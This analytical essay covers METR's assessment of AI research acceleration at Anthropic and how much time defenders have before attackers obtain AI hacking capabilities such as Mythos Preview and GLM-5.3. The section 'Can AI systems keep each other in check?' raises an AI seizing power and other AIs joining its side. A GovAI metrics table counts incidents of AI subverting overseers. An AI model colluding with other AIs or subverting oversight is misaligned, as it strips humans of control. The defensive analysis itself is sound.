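The 29 points a year come from the most detailed outside look at any AI company's internal progress so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, lists what Anthropic shared:

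- benchmark scores for internal models
- records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute
- headcounts and internal surveys of staff
- counts of merged code
- spending on AI agents over time

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, on topics that both sides had agreed in advance and that left out particularly sensitive matters.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much measured progress in the past year as in the previous two.

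METR is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Anthropic uses much more compute than it used to, but the growth in compute has not sped up. In the podcast essay *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The timing also suggests that AI is the cause, since progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

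METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of today's acceleration. By the AECI figure, Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before. If 80% of that increase comes from AI, AI contributes roughly 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies only to the present. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind this estimate.

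METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or ideas. It found no significant bottleneck, but it changed its view several times during the investigation and isn't confident in the result.

### What the unreleased models add

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published lower estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card was about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae explains. The table compares the main estimates.

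| Estimate | Basis | Progress relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's own estimate, about six weeks before METR's | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | AECI without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR, benchmarks | AECI with the newest internal models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | All the evidence, including what Anthropic removed | about 2 (1.3–3) |
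| dprkay | AECI, with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards | 1.63 |
| Toby Ord | AECI, with Mythos treated as a one-off gain | about 1.4 |

The new models raised the estimate by only 0.2, which is small compared with the width of the interval. For Mowshowitz, they matter more as evidence against a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. That evidence is decent, but if some of the three new models are versions of models already on the chart, it is weaker than three independent data points would be.

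### One jump or a faster pace

Ord, a philosopher, offers the best public objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. A line drawn through that gain looks steeper even if the pace before and after it has changed much less. Ord's estimate is 1.4 after allowing for the gain.

Earlier data from Anthropic lend him some support. Mythos Preview scored nearly six points above the old trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later and belongs to a smaller family of models, scored only about one point above it. Anthropic's first estimates also depended heavily on where the new line began, because there were so few models after the change that a single strong one could more than double the result. Growth had risen 1.86-fold if the line began at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it began one model later.

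Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic had left in. METR tried other statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out particular models, and nearly every version still gave about twice the old speed. These checks help answer the charge that METR picked a convenient calculation, but they are less useful against Ord's objection because refitting the same line can't distinguish the effect of a large training run from that of faster research.

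Anthropic's history may also be a misleading baseline. If its progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration. The speed-up does look smaller when METR compares Anthropic with its rivals instead of with its past. Anthropic might have been catching up, or it might have tuned its models less closely to the tests. Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced.

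AECI also covers only tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work could be slower. Naam finds that between June and October, the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly than benchmark trends implied. But METR notes that growth in AI's mathematics scores has hardly sped up even as AI solves famous open problems, so the index may sometimes understate what models can do.

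The debate has changed some sceptics' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, also at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and now says he was seriously wrong. Based on the public evidence, some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, and a doubling of the pace of progress is plausible. The assessment provides no direct evidence about any other company.

### Evidence that only METR has seen

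METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

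Both reasons are believable, but readers must still trust METR, and they have some grounds to do so. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR was also able to say openly that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

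The people who saw all the evidence still disagreed. Most of the METR staff on the project came to think that progress had roughly doubled, but researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together. More access would therefore narrow the dispute but not necessarily end it.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

The exact number matters more because Anthropic has attached a commitment to it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety framework. As Cotra (2026) summarises the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

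In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

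METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

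An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic could have crossed its threshold months ago or not yet reached it, and a yes-or-no statement leaves out that uncertainty.

Anthropic's position changed within weeks. It first wrote in its IPO papers that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a later filing, it said it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models, according to Rodriguez. McCandlish had also promised a report "in the coming weeks" analyzing Anthropic's pace and where it stands against the policy.

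### Two companies' measures of automation

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

The index leaves out much of what METR was trying to measure. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less by working alone. A researcher who uses Claude for every experiment but directs each one personally adds nothing to the share that Claude leads. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the same staff could finish 1.35 times as much, well short of a doubling. The index's growth from almost nothing to a quarter is good evidence that Claude is doing more on its own, but it can't be converted into a speed of progress.

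In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its milestone of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set priorities. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

An AI intern that fails at about half of the tasks that take an afternoon, as OpenAI's agents did in October, may still be useful, since OpenAI can run many at once and keep the attempts that work. But a system can meet the definition by completing only some tasks that take a few days, though a reader might assume it completes most of them.

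The two announcements don't show which company is ahead, because Anthropic reports a share of all its research while OpenAI describes a kind of task its system can do. OpenAI's next target is to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment.

### Why staff estimates mislead

The highest estimates come from employees. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model in October estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the average estimate was half that. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

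METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in a May review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI fully automates research.

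That earlier research compared people's impressions with measured times. The programmers whom AI slowed down in METR's trial of early 2025 believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In February 2026, METR (2026) published newer results:

| Group | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers in the early 2025 study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Some of the same programmers, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
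| Newly recruited programmers, later | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results suggest that AI had begun to help, though both intervals include no effect. The estimates may also be too low, because some of the people and tasks that gain most from AI had dropped out of the experiment. People usually suspect self-reports of the opposite bias, overstating how much AI helps.

People can correctly estimate how much faster they work and still overestimate how much more value they produce. One Anthropic researcher described colleagues giving Claude ten ideas to see which succeeded. If only the first idea would have been tried otherwise, and it is worth 100 while the other nine are worth 5 each, testing all ten produces 1.45 times the value from ten times as many ideas.

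In May, METR (2026) designed a survey to measure value more directly. Respondents estimate the increase in value from AI tools in three ways and say how much they would want to be paid to give the tools up. Comparing the answers can reveal apparent inconsistencies, such as when someone reports a tenfold gain but would give up the tools for a small sum.

Counting code doesn't rely on people's memory, but it doesn't measure how valuable the code is. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, nevertheless infers that coding agents alone at least double a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

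Such an inference can use a standard formula that gives coding a weight of one third in research output and everything else a weight of two thirds. Eight times as much coding then doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. But Kwa's conclusion assumes that each line of code is as good and as compact as before. The gap between code written and software released in the GitHub data is a reason to doubt that the extra code is worth as much.

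### From a faster company to faster researchers

The polls are weak, but a figure as high as 12 is not absurd. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

The calculation divides progress in AI models between more training compute and better methods. If each used to provide half of all progress, and compute keeps contributing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If methods used to provide two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for other uncertainties, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

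Better methods require researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discovery two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour and stresses that it is very uncertain.

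The estimate depends heavily on how much weight is given to labour. If methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast, a weight of 0.3 implies about 21 times the labour, a weight of 0.5 about 6 times, and a weight of 0.7 less than 4 times. Cotra's figure of ten and the staff's figure of twelve are close, but both are too imprecise for the agreement to confirm either.

If researchers were 12 times as productive, methods would improve about 3.5 times as fast, and overall progress would be 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, before accounting for diminishing returns. Employees could therefore be right that they are 12 times as productive even if their company's models were improving only twice as fast.

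### Narrow and broad acceleration

None of this necessarily raises economic output yet. The economist Tom Cunningham and co-authors distinguish *narrow acceleration*, in which AI speeds up AI research, from *broad acceleration*, in which it raises output across the economy. METR's assessment covers only narrow acceleration.

Narrow acceleration can happen first because only a small part of the economy has to change. A company has to change how its own researchers work, and they already know the systems well. Broad acceleration also requires changes in hospitals, builders and law firms, where adoption takes time. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Observer, which is less than a thousandth of world output over the same period. Even if its research had sped up tenfold, that work would barely show up in the national accounts.

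Faster AI progress can lead to faster growth in economic output. Better models give customers more reason to adopt them, and AI that can do research may also be able to do much other skilled work. But the link is weak, because a company short of computing power might keep more of it for research and sell less to customers, which would speed up progress while holding back output.

Flat economic output is poor evidence that AI research has not sped up, and rapid research is equally poor evidence that output is about to rise, particularly if models are improving mostly on tasks that a computer can check. For defenders, a speedup in AI research is more urgent than a rise in output because it shortens the time before attackers could have stronger models, whether or not the economy has changed.

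### Metrics proposed by GovAI

Regular figures from inside companies would show narrow acceleration sooner than occasional investigations would. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, propose metrics to track how far companies have automated AI research, how this affects progress, and whether human oversight keeps up. They recommend that companies and independent groups start collecting the data, with support from governments.

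Three examples show the range:

| Metric | What a change could mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | A rising share for computing, compared with staff, suggests that machines are doing more of the work | Chip prices and salaries also move it |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on coding and more on review suggests that AI has taken over the coding | The new code may need more review because it is worse |
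| Incidents of AI subversion | More cases of AI systems working against their overseers suggest that oversight is failing | Better monitoring also finds more cases |

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $3 billion on computing for research, so capital's share of research spending is 75%. If spending on computing rises to $9 billion and the payroll stays the same, the share becomes 90%. That could mean that AI agents are doing work people used to do, or that the company is running larger experiments. Separate figures for the computing used by AI agents would help distinguish the two.

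These metrics have an advantage over staff polls because nobody has to imagine how productive they would be without AI. Anthropic gave METR some of the necessary data, including headcounts and spending on AI agents. The time researchers spend reviewing work is especially useful alongside the share of work that AI leads. If Claude leads more of the research while people spend fewer hours checking it, either the checks have become more efficient or some of the work is going unchecked.

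## Working out how much time defenders have

Whether defenders can prepare for a dangerous AI capability depends on two lengths of time. The *warning window* runs from the day defenders learn of the capability, or gain it themselves, to the day attackers obtain it. Hardening takes time too, from the decision to start until the repaired systems are in use. The difference is the defenders' margin:

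margin = warning window − time needed to harden

Defenders finish first if the margin is positive, and if it is negative, its size is how long attackers have the capability before the defences are complete. The formula doesn't include the growth rate of output, although growth could affect either term indirectly.

### A slow takeoff with too little time

Suppose world output grows 19% a year for four years. It doubles by month 48 without doubling in any single year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. In month 6, a company's new model becomes able to break into the software that hospitals and power companies use. The company tells defenders in month 8. In month 14, another developer publishes an *open-weight* model with the same ability, which anyone, including attackers, can download, run and modify.

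The warning window is six months. If the hardening takes 18 months, defenders finish in month 26, which is 12 months after attackers get the capability (a margin of −12 months). When attackers get it, output is only 22% above its starting level, and the four-year doubling won't be complete for almost three more years.

| What changes | Warning window | Time to harden | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 18 months | −12 months |
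| The company discloses the capability at once, in month 6 | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| Defenders start in month 4 because of the growth figures | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| Open-weight models take until month 20 | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Defenders halve the length of the job | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Attackers steal the model in month 9 | 1 | 18 | −17 |
| Immediate disclosure, open-weight models in month 20 and a halved job | 14 | 9 | +5 |

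Immediate disclosure recovers only two months because the company kept the capability secret for only two. Halving the job recovers nine.

If growth jumps to 19% at the start of this scenario, the first American quarterly figures to show it come out in about month 4, before the dangerous model exists. Anyone who treats them as an alarm can start work early. But the figures don't show which systems are in danger, and the work still finishes eight months late. If output grew 5% a year instead, every other margin in the table would be the same.

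Some people can still be protected when the margin is negative. If the work proceeds evenly, defenders have done a third of it by month 14, and they can do the most important third first.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, provides real dates for the same calculation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff got access to an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against a general release and offered the model to about 50 organisations for defensive work through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more.

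GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, caught up, at least on some tests. The table lists these events beside the US GDP releases from the same months.

| Date in 2026 | AI models | US GDP releases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | | First estimate for late 2025: 1.4% |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | |
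| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to customers | |
| End of April | | First estimate for the first quarter: 2.0% |
| 28 May | | Second estimate: 1.6% |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | |
| 25 June | | Third estimate: 2.1% |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and releases it that month | |
| 29–30 September | Anthropic reports that comparable models "have now arrived" | Annual update: first quarter raised to 2.5% |
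| End of October | | First estimate for the third quarter: 3.4% |

Z.ai's announcement came 129 days after Anthropic's, or just over four months. It came 171 days after the first internal use of Anthropic's model, so six weeks of secrecy reduced the possible warning time by about a quarter. Organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June had the model for at most 73 days before Z.ai's announcement. Those outside the project had the warning but not the model, though they could buy access to GPT-5.5, another strong hacking model. It is closed, so OpenAI can monitor its users and ban them.

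Nobody could have learned this from the GDP releases. The first estimate covering any of the model's internal use came out about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and put growth at an ordinary 2.0%. The first to look strong, 3.4%, came out more than two months after GLM-5.3 and was still below the rates of mid-2025. The American economy was not in a takeoff by any output measure, so the case can't show how the timing would work out at 19% growth. But it is a clear example of a dangerous capability appearing and spreading without visibly affecting output.

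### Whether GLM-5.3 really caught up

The figure of 129 days depends on GLM-5.3 having matched Mythos Preview, which is only partly established. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests. In one test of attacks on part of Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference could be due to chance. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while two other popular open-weight models scored zero (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). The case for parity therefore rests on GLM-5.3 alone, although a single capable model is enough for attackers.

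Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits from alarm about an open-weight competitor. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.3 and, according to Tom's Hardware, reached a similar conclusion.

Epoch AI's results are less clear. In October it combined many hacking benchmarks into one index and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had also put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview at building certain attacks but still be weaker overall. If so, defenders still had time after August to prepare for some threats.

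### How far behind open-weight models are

Defenders can't know in advance when an open-weight model will match a new closed one, but past lags give a rough idea. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking and describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
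|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them. In July, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, AISI also cautioned that the results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.

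The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the general lag of four months would be closer to eight. But the post notes that outside companies may run the open-weight models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

A lag of four months means that the best closed models had today's open-weight scores four months ago. The warning window for defenders is the time open-weight models will take to reach today's closed scores. Epoch AI also gives the May gap as 8 points on its capabilities index. If open-weight models improve by 15 points a year, they will need more than six months to gain those 8 points.

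If defenders wait for a closed model's release before starting a job, they can finish in time only if the job takes less time than the lag before open-weight models catch up. With a lag of four to seven months, an 18-month job finishes 11 to 14 months late. Even with the longest lag in the table, ten months, it finishes eight months late.

### How long repairs take

Before a software flaw stops being dangerous, someone has to confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, write a fix, and get users to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives the best public figures on how long this takes. They cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain.

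| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rates a suspected flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| People check the flaw | 1,752 |
| The check confirms it as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers receive a report, in some cases without a prior check | 530 |
| Maintainers fix the flaw | 75 |

Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, yet maintainers had fixed only 14% of those it had reported. If the average includes only completed fixes, it is too low because it leaves out the slow ones still in progress. The 14% may be low partly because many reports were recent and because, Anthropic thinks, it missed some unannounced fixes. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Across flaws of every severity, the fixed share was lower, at 97 of 1,596 (about 6%), according to Anthropic figures quoted by Openwall (2026), a security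 website.

Outsiders doubt some of these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier finds it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a set of findings that included three false alarms, a bug with no security effect and one real flaw. In Anthropic's much larger sample, 91% of the checked findings were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. If many of the remaining findings are harmless, the backlog is smaller than it looks, but somebody still has to check them.

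Organisations that control their own code move much faster. Business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that, as well as finding the bugs, its engineers had to connect the AI to their whole repair process, for example to recognise known bugs.

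Installing a fix can take longer than writing it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that companies often have to test an update first and may have to shut systems down to apply it. Most cyberattacks therefore use known flaws. ActiveState, a software company with a product to sell, says dealing with a critical flaw takes more than 60 days on average, but gives no source.

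Suppose a fix takes two weeks to write and users need another 45 days to install it, roughly as long as security researchers conventionally wait before publishing details. The total is 59 days, so in a 129-day window, maintainers had to hear about a flaw by 16 June for the fix to be installed before Z.ai's announcement. On 22 May, Anthropic still had 827 confirmed serious flaws to report. To meet the 16 June deadline, it would have had to report them all in 25 days, when it had reported only 530 serious flaws so far and maintainers were already overloaded.

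### When the fix reveals the flaw

Defenders can also have much less time when a software fix becomes public before users receive the update. This often happens with open-source software, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000, after more than $100,000 of research and preparation. Spending about $100,000 on Chrome produced no working attack.

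The Firefox attacks took less than two days to develop, and Firefox updates weekly. For a user who waits a full week for the fix, the margin is −5 days. The margin is far worse for software that companies update monthly. Digital Today reports even faster attacks on two less familiar programs, 20 hours and less than 10 hours after their flaws became public, though it doesn't establish that the attackers used AI.

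Whether defenders have enough time depends on the size of the task. Four months is enough to fix one flaw, but not to install every fix in every hospital. Each published fix can also leave users who are slow to install it briefly worse off.

### Can AI systems keep each other in check?

People who welcome a slow takeoff sometimes argue that no single AI system could do much harm because many others would be almost as capable. If one system broke into banks or tried to seize power, the others could detect it, repair the flaws it was using and help people shut it down. This requires the other systems to be nearly as good as the attacker at the relevant skills, and to be already running in the places under attack with permission to act. They also must not share the attacker's faults or join its side.

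Rival AI companies appear close in capability. On Epoch AI's general index, OpenAI's best public model of spring 2026 scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The best Chinese models scored 150 to 152. A general score can hide a large lead in one area, such as Mythos Preview's lead in hacking, but that lead was brief. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers 58 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. The evidence mostly supports the argument among the leading American companies.

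There is much less evidence that the defences are in place. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). One company's AI helped defend against another's, much as the argument predicts. But safeguards had stopped the leading American models from helping, even though they were capable of it. A hospital without engineers like Hugging Face's would have found it harder to switch models during an attack.

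We can't tell from output growth whether either condition holds. An economy can grow 19% a year because one company's AI does half the work or because twenty companies sell equally good systems. Wide use of AI might make defensive AI easier to install, since more firms would have the staff and contracts for it. But a hospital that uses AI to write letters can still have unfixed security flaws in its scanners.

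### A takeoff that speeds up

Rivals with a constant delay can also fall further behind in capability. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes an economic model in which takeoff lasts 18 months. It starts when AI automates the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates because computing power keeps growing and because better AI makes research faster. With Gan's numbers, the share *F* of the takeoff completed by month *t* is

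*F* = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)]

| Month | Share of the takeoff completed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 15 | 49% |
| 17 | 75% |
| 18 | 100% |

Half of the takeoff happens in the last three months. In month 15, someone who extrapolated from the average pace so far would expect to have more than a year left.

If a rival stays exactly six months behind, it trails by 10% of the whole takeoff at month 6 and by 71% at month 18. Systems that could check each other early on might therefore be badly mismatched by the end.

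The result depends on Gan's assumptions, which he presents as a scenario, not an estimate. He takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that, with the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. If better AI didn't speed up research at all and the takeoff still took 18 months, the second half would last nearly seven months. The midpoint also depends on how the index is scaled, because the index has no natural unit.

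In the model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because at first most of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it gains less from them as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. A pause by the leading company could therefore lengthen defenders' warning window by more than past lags suggest, provided that the followers are short of computing power.

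### What could improve the margin

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, and in 2026 some of them had it first. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Attackers can't reuse a flaw once everyone has installed the fix, so a head start has lasting value. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a later stage in which organisations use AI to find and repair flaws in software they have bought, without waiting for the seller. That would shorten the hardening itself, where the largest gains in the illustrative takeoff came from. But organisations would still have to test the repairs, and large companies with good engineers usually get the best AI first.

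Giving attackers and defenders the same AI also doesn't make them equally quick. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, saying a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

Attackers also face delays. They have to choose victims, get past people who are watching for them and turn a break-in into money. Even on AISI's undefended test networks, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the 32-step attack. Tom's Hardware notes that running a modified copy of GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes a lot of computing power. Any such delay lengthens the warning window, but it would have to be very long for defenders to finish a big job in time. With the 129-day window of 2026,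 an 18-month job would finish in time only if attackers needed almost 14 more months. Low prices would tend to shorten the window. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2, about half as much as with the Claude models it compared.

The most promising reply is that smaller incidents will prompt people to prepare before the worst capability exists. To finish an 18-month job by month 14 of the illustrative takeoff, defenders would have to start four months before the takeoff begins and ten months before any company has the dangerous model. Gradual progress in capability could give them enough warning, since weaker hacking models would come first. Firefox is an encouraging example, because Mozilla's engineers had already found many flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, and monthly security fixes rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before the surge in April. But Claude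 Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and many organisations still leave known flaws unrepaired after years of attacks that exploit them.

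## Deciding which signals should prompt action

The best signal for a decision is the earliest relevant one. Capability tests and evidence of internal use should therefore prompt security work, because hospitals that need 18 months to repair their software can't wait for economic data. Governments can often wait for such data when planning a tax reform, so labour and tax policy can mostly respond to data on adoption and output.

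| Signal | Typical delay | Main error | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records of internal use | None for the company, up to three months or more for officials | The company decides what to assess and share | Secure the model, brief the government, warn the most exposed organisations |
| Tests for one threat, such as hacking | Days to weeks after release, sooner if testers get early access | Test networks lack active defences | Start hardening the systems at risk |
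| General capability scores | About 30 days after release | Tidy tasks overstate performance on messy work | Review plans and order tests for particular threats |
| An open-weight model that matches a dangerous closed one | About six weeks for GLM-5.3 | A match on a few tests may not hold overall | Assume attackers have the capability and shield whatever is still unrepaired |
| Adoption surveys and AI companies' revenue | Weeks | Surveys count light and heavy users alike | Build retraining and benefit systems |
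| National output and productivity | 30 days for a first estimate, two years or more to confirm a small change | Revisions, and spending on data centres | Adjust taxes, benefits and public spending |

Economic indicators such as those in Stanford's Takeoff Tracker belong in the last row. A rise in capital's share of income, for example, is a good reason to reconsider how a country taxes wages and profits, but it wouldn't help a hospital choose which scanner to repair.

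Sarma and colleagues divide policy in much the same way, with two qualifications. A security agency should ask whether a new capability changes the balance between attackers and defenders, since a model may contain a lot of information about a weapon without helping anyone build it. And governments can wait for job losses before spending money on displaced workers only if the means of spending it already exist, because retraining programmes and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. They think support for research and skills needs no signal, because stopping and restarting it is costly.

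### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers choose explicit triggers in advance for reassessing their plans. Their two examples are AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is far off.

A trigger should start a review rather than set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations, and benchmarks that people expected to last for years have become too easy for them, but policy has hardly changed. People disagree about what such a milestone means when it happens, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

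Annual reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. Sarma and colleagues suggest an approach closer to quantitative finance, in which analysts follow many imperfect indicators and update quickly. The events of 2026 support this approach. An annual review on a fixed date would have had only about a 35% chance of falling within the 129 days between the announcements of Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Their own report was also soon out of date. Its indicator table, compiled in early 2026, describes AI models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations autonomously in areas such as cybersecurity, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that April.

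### Has AI reached either trigger?

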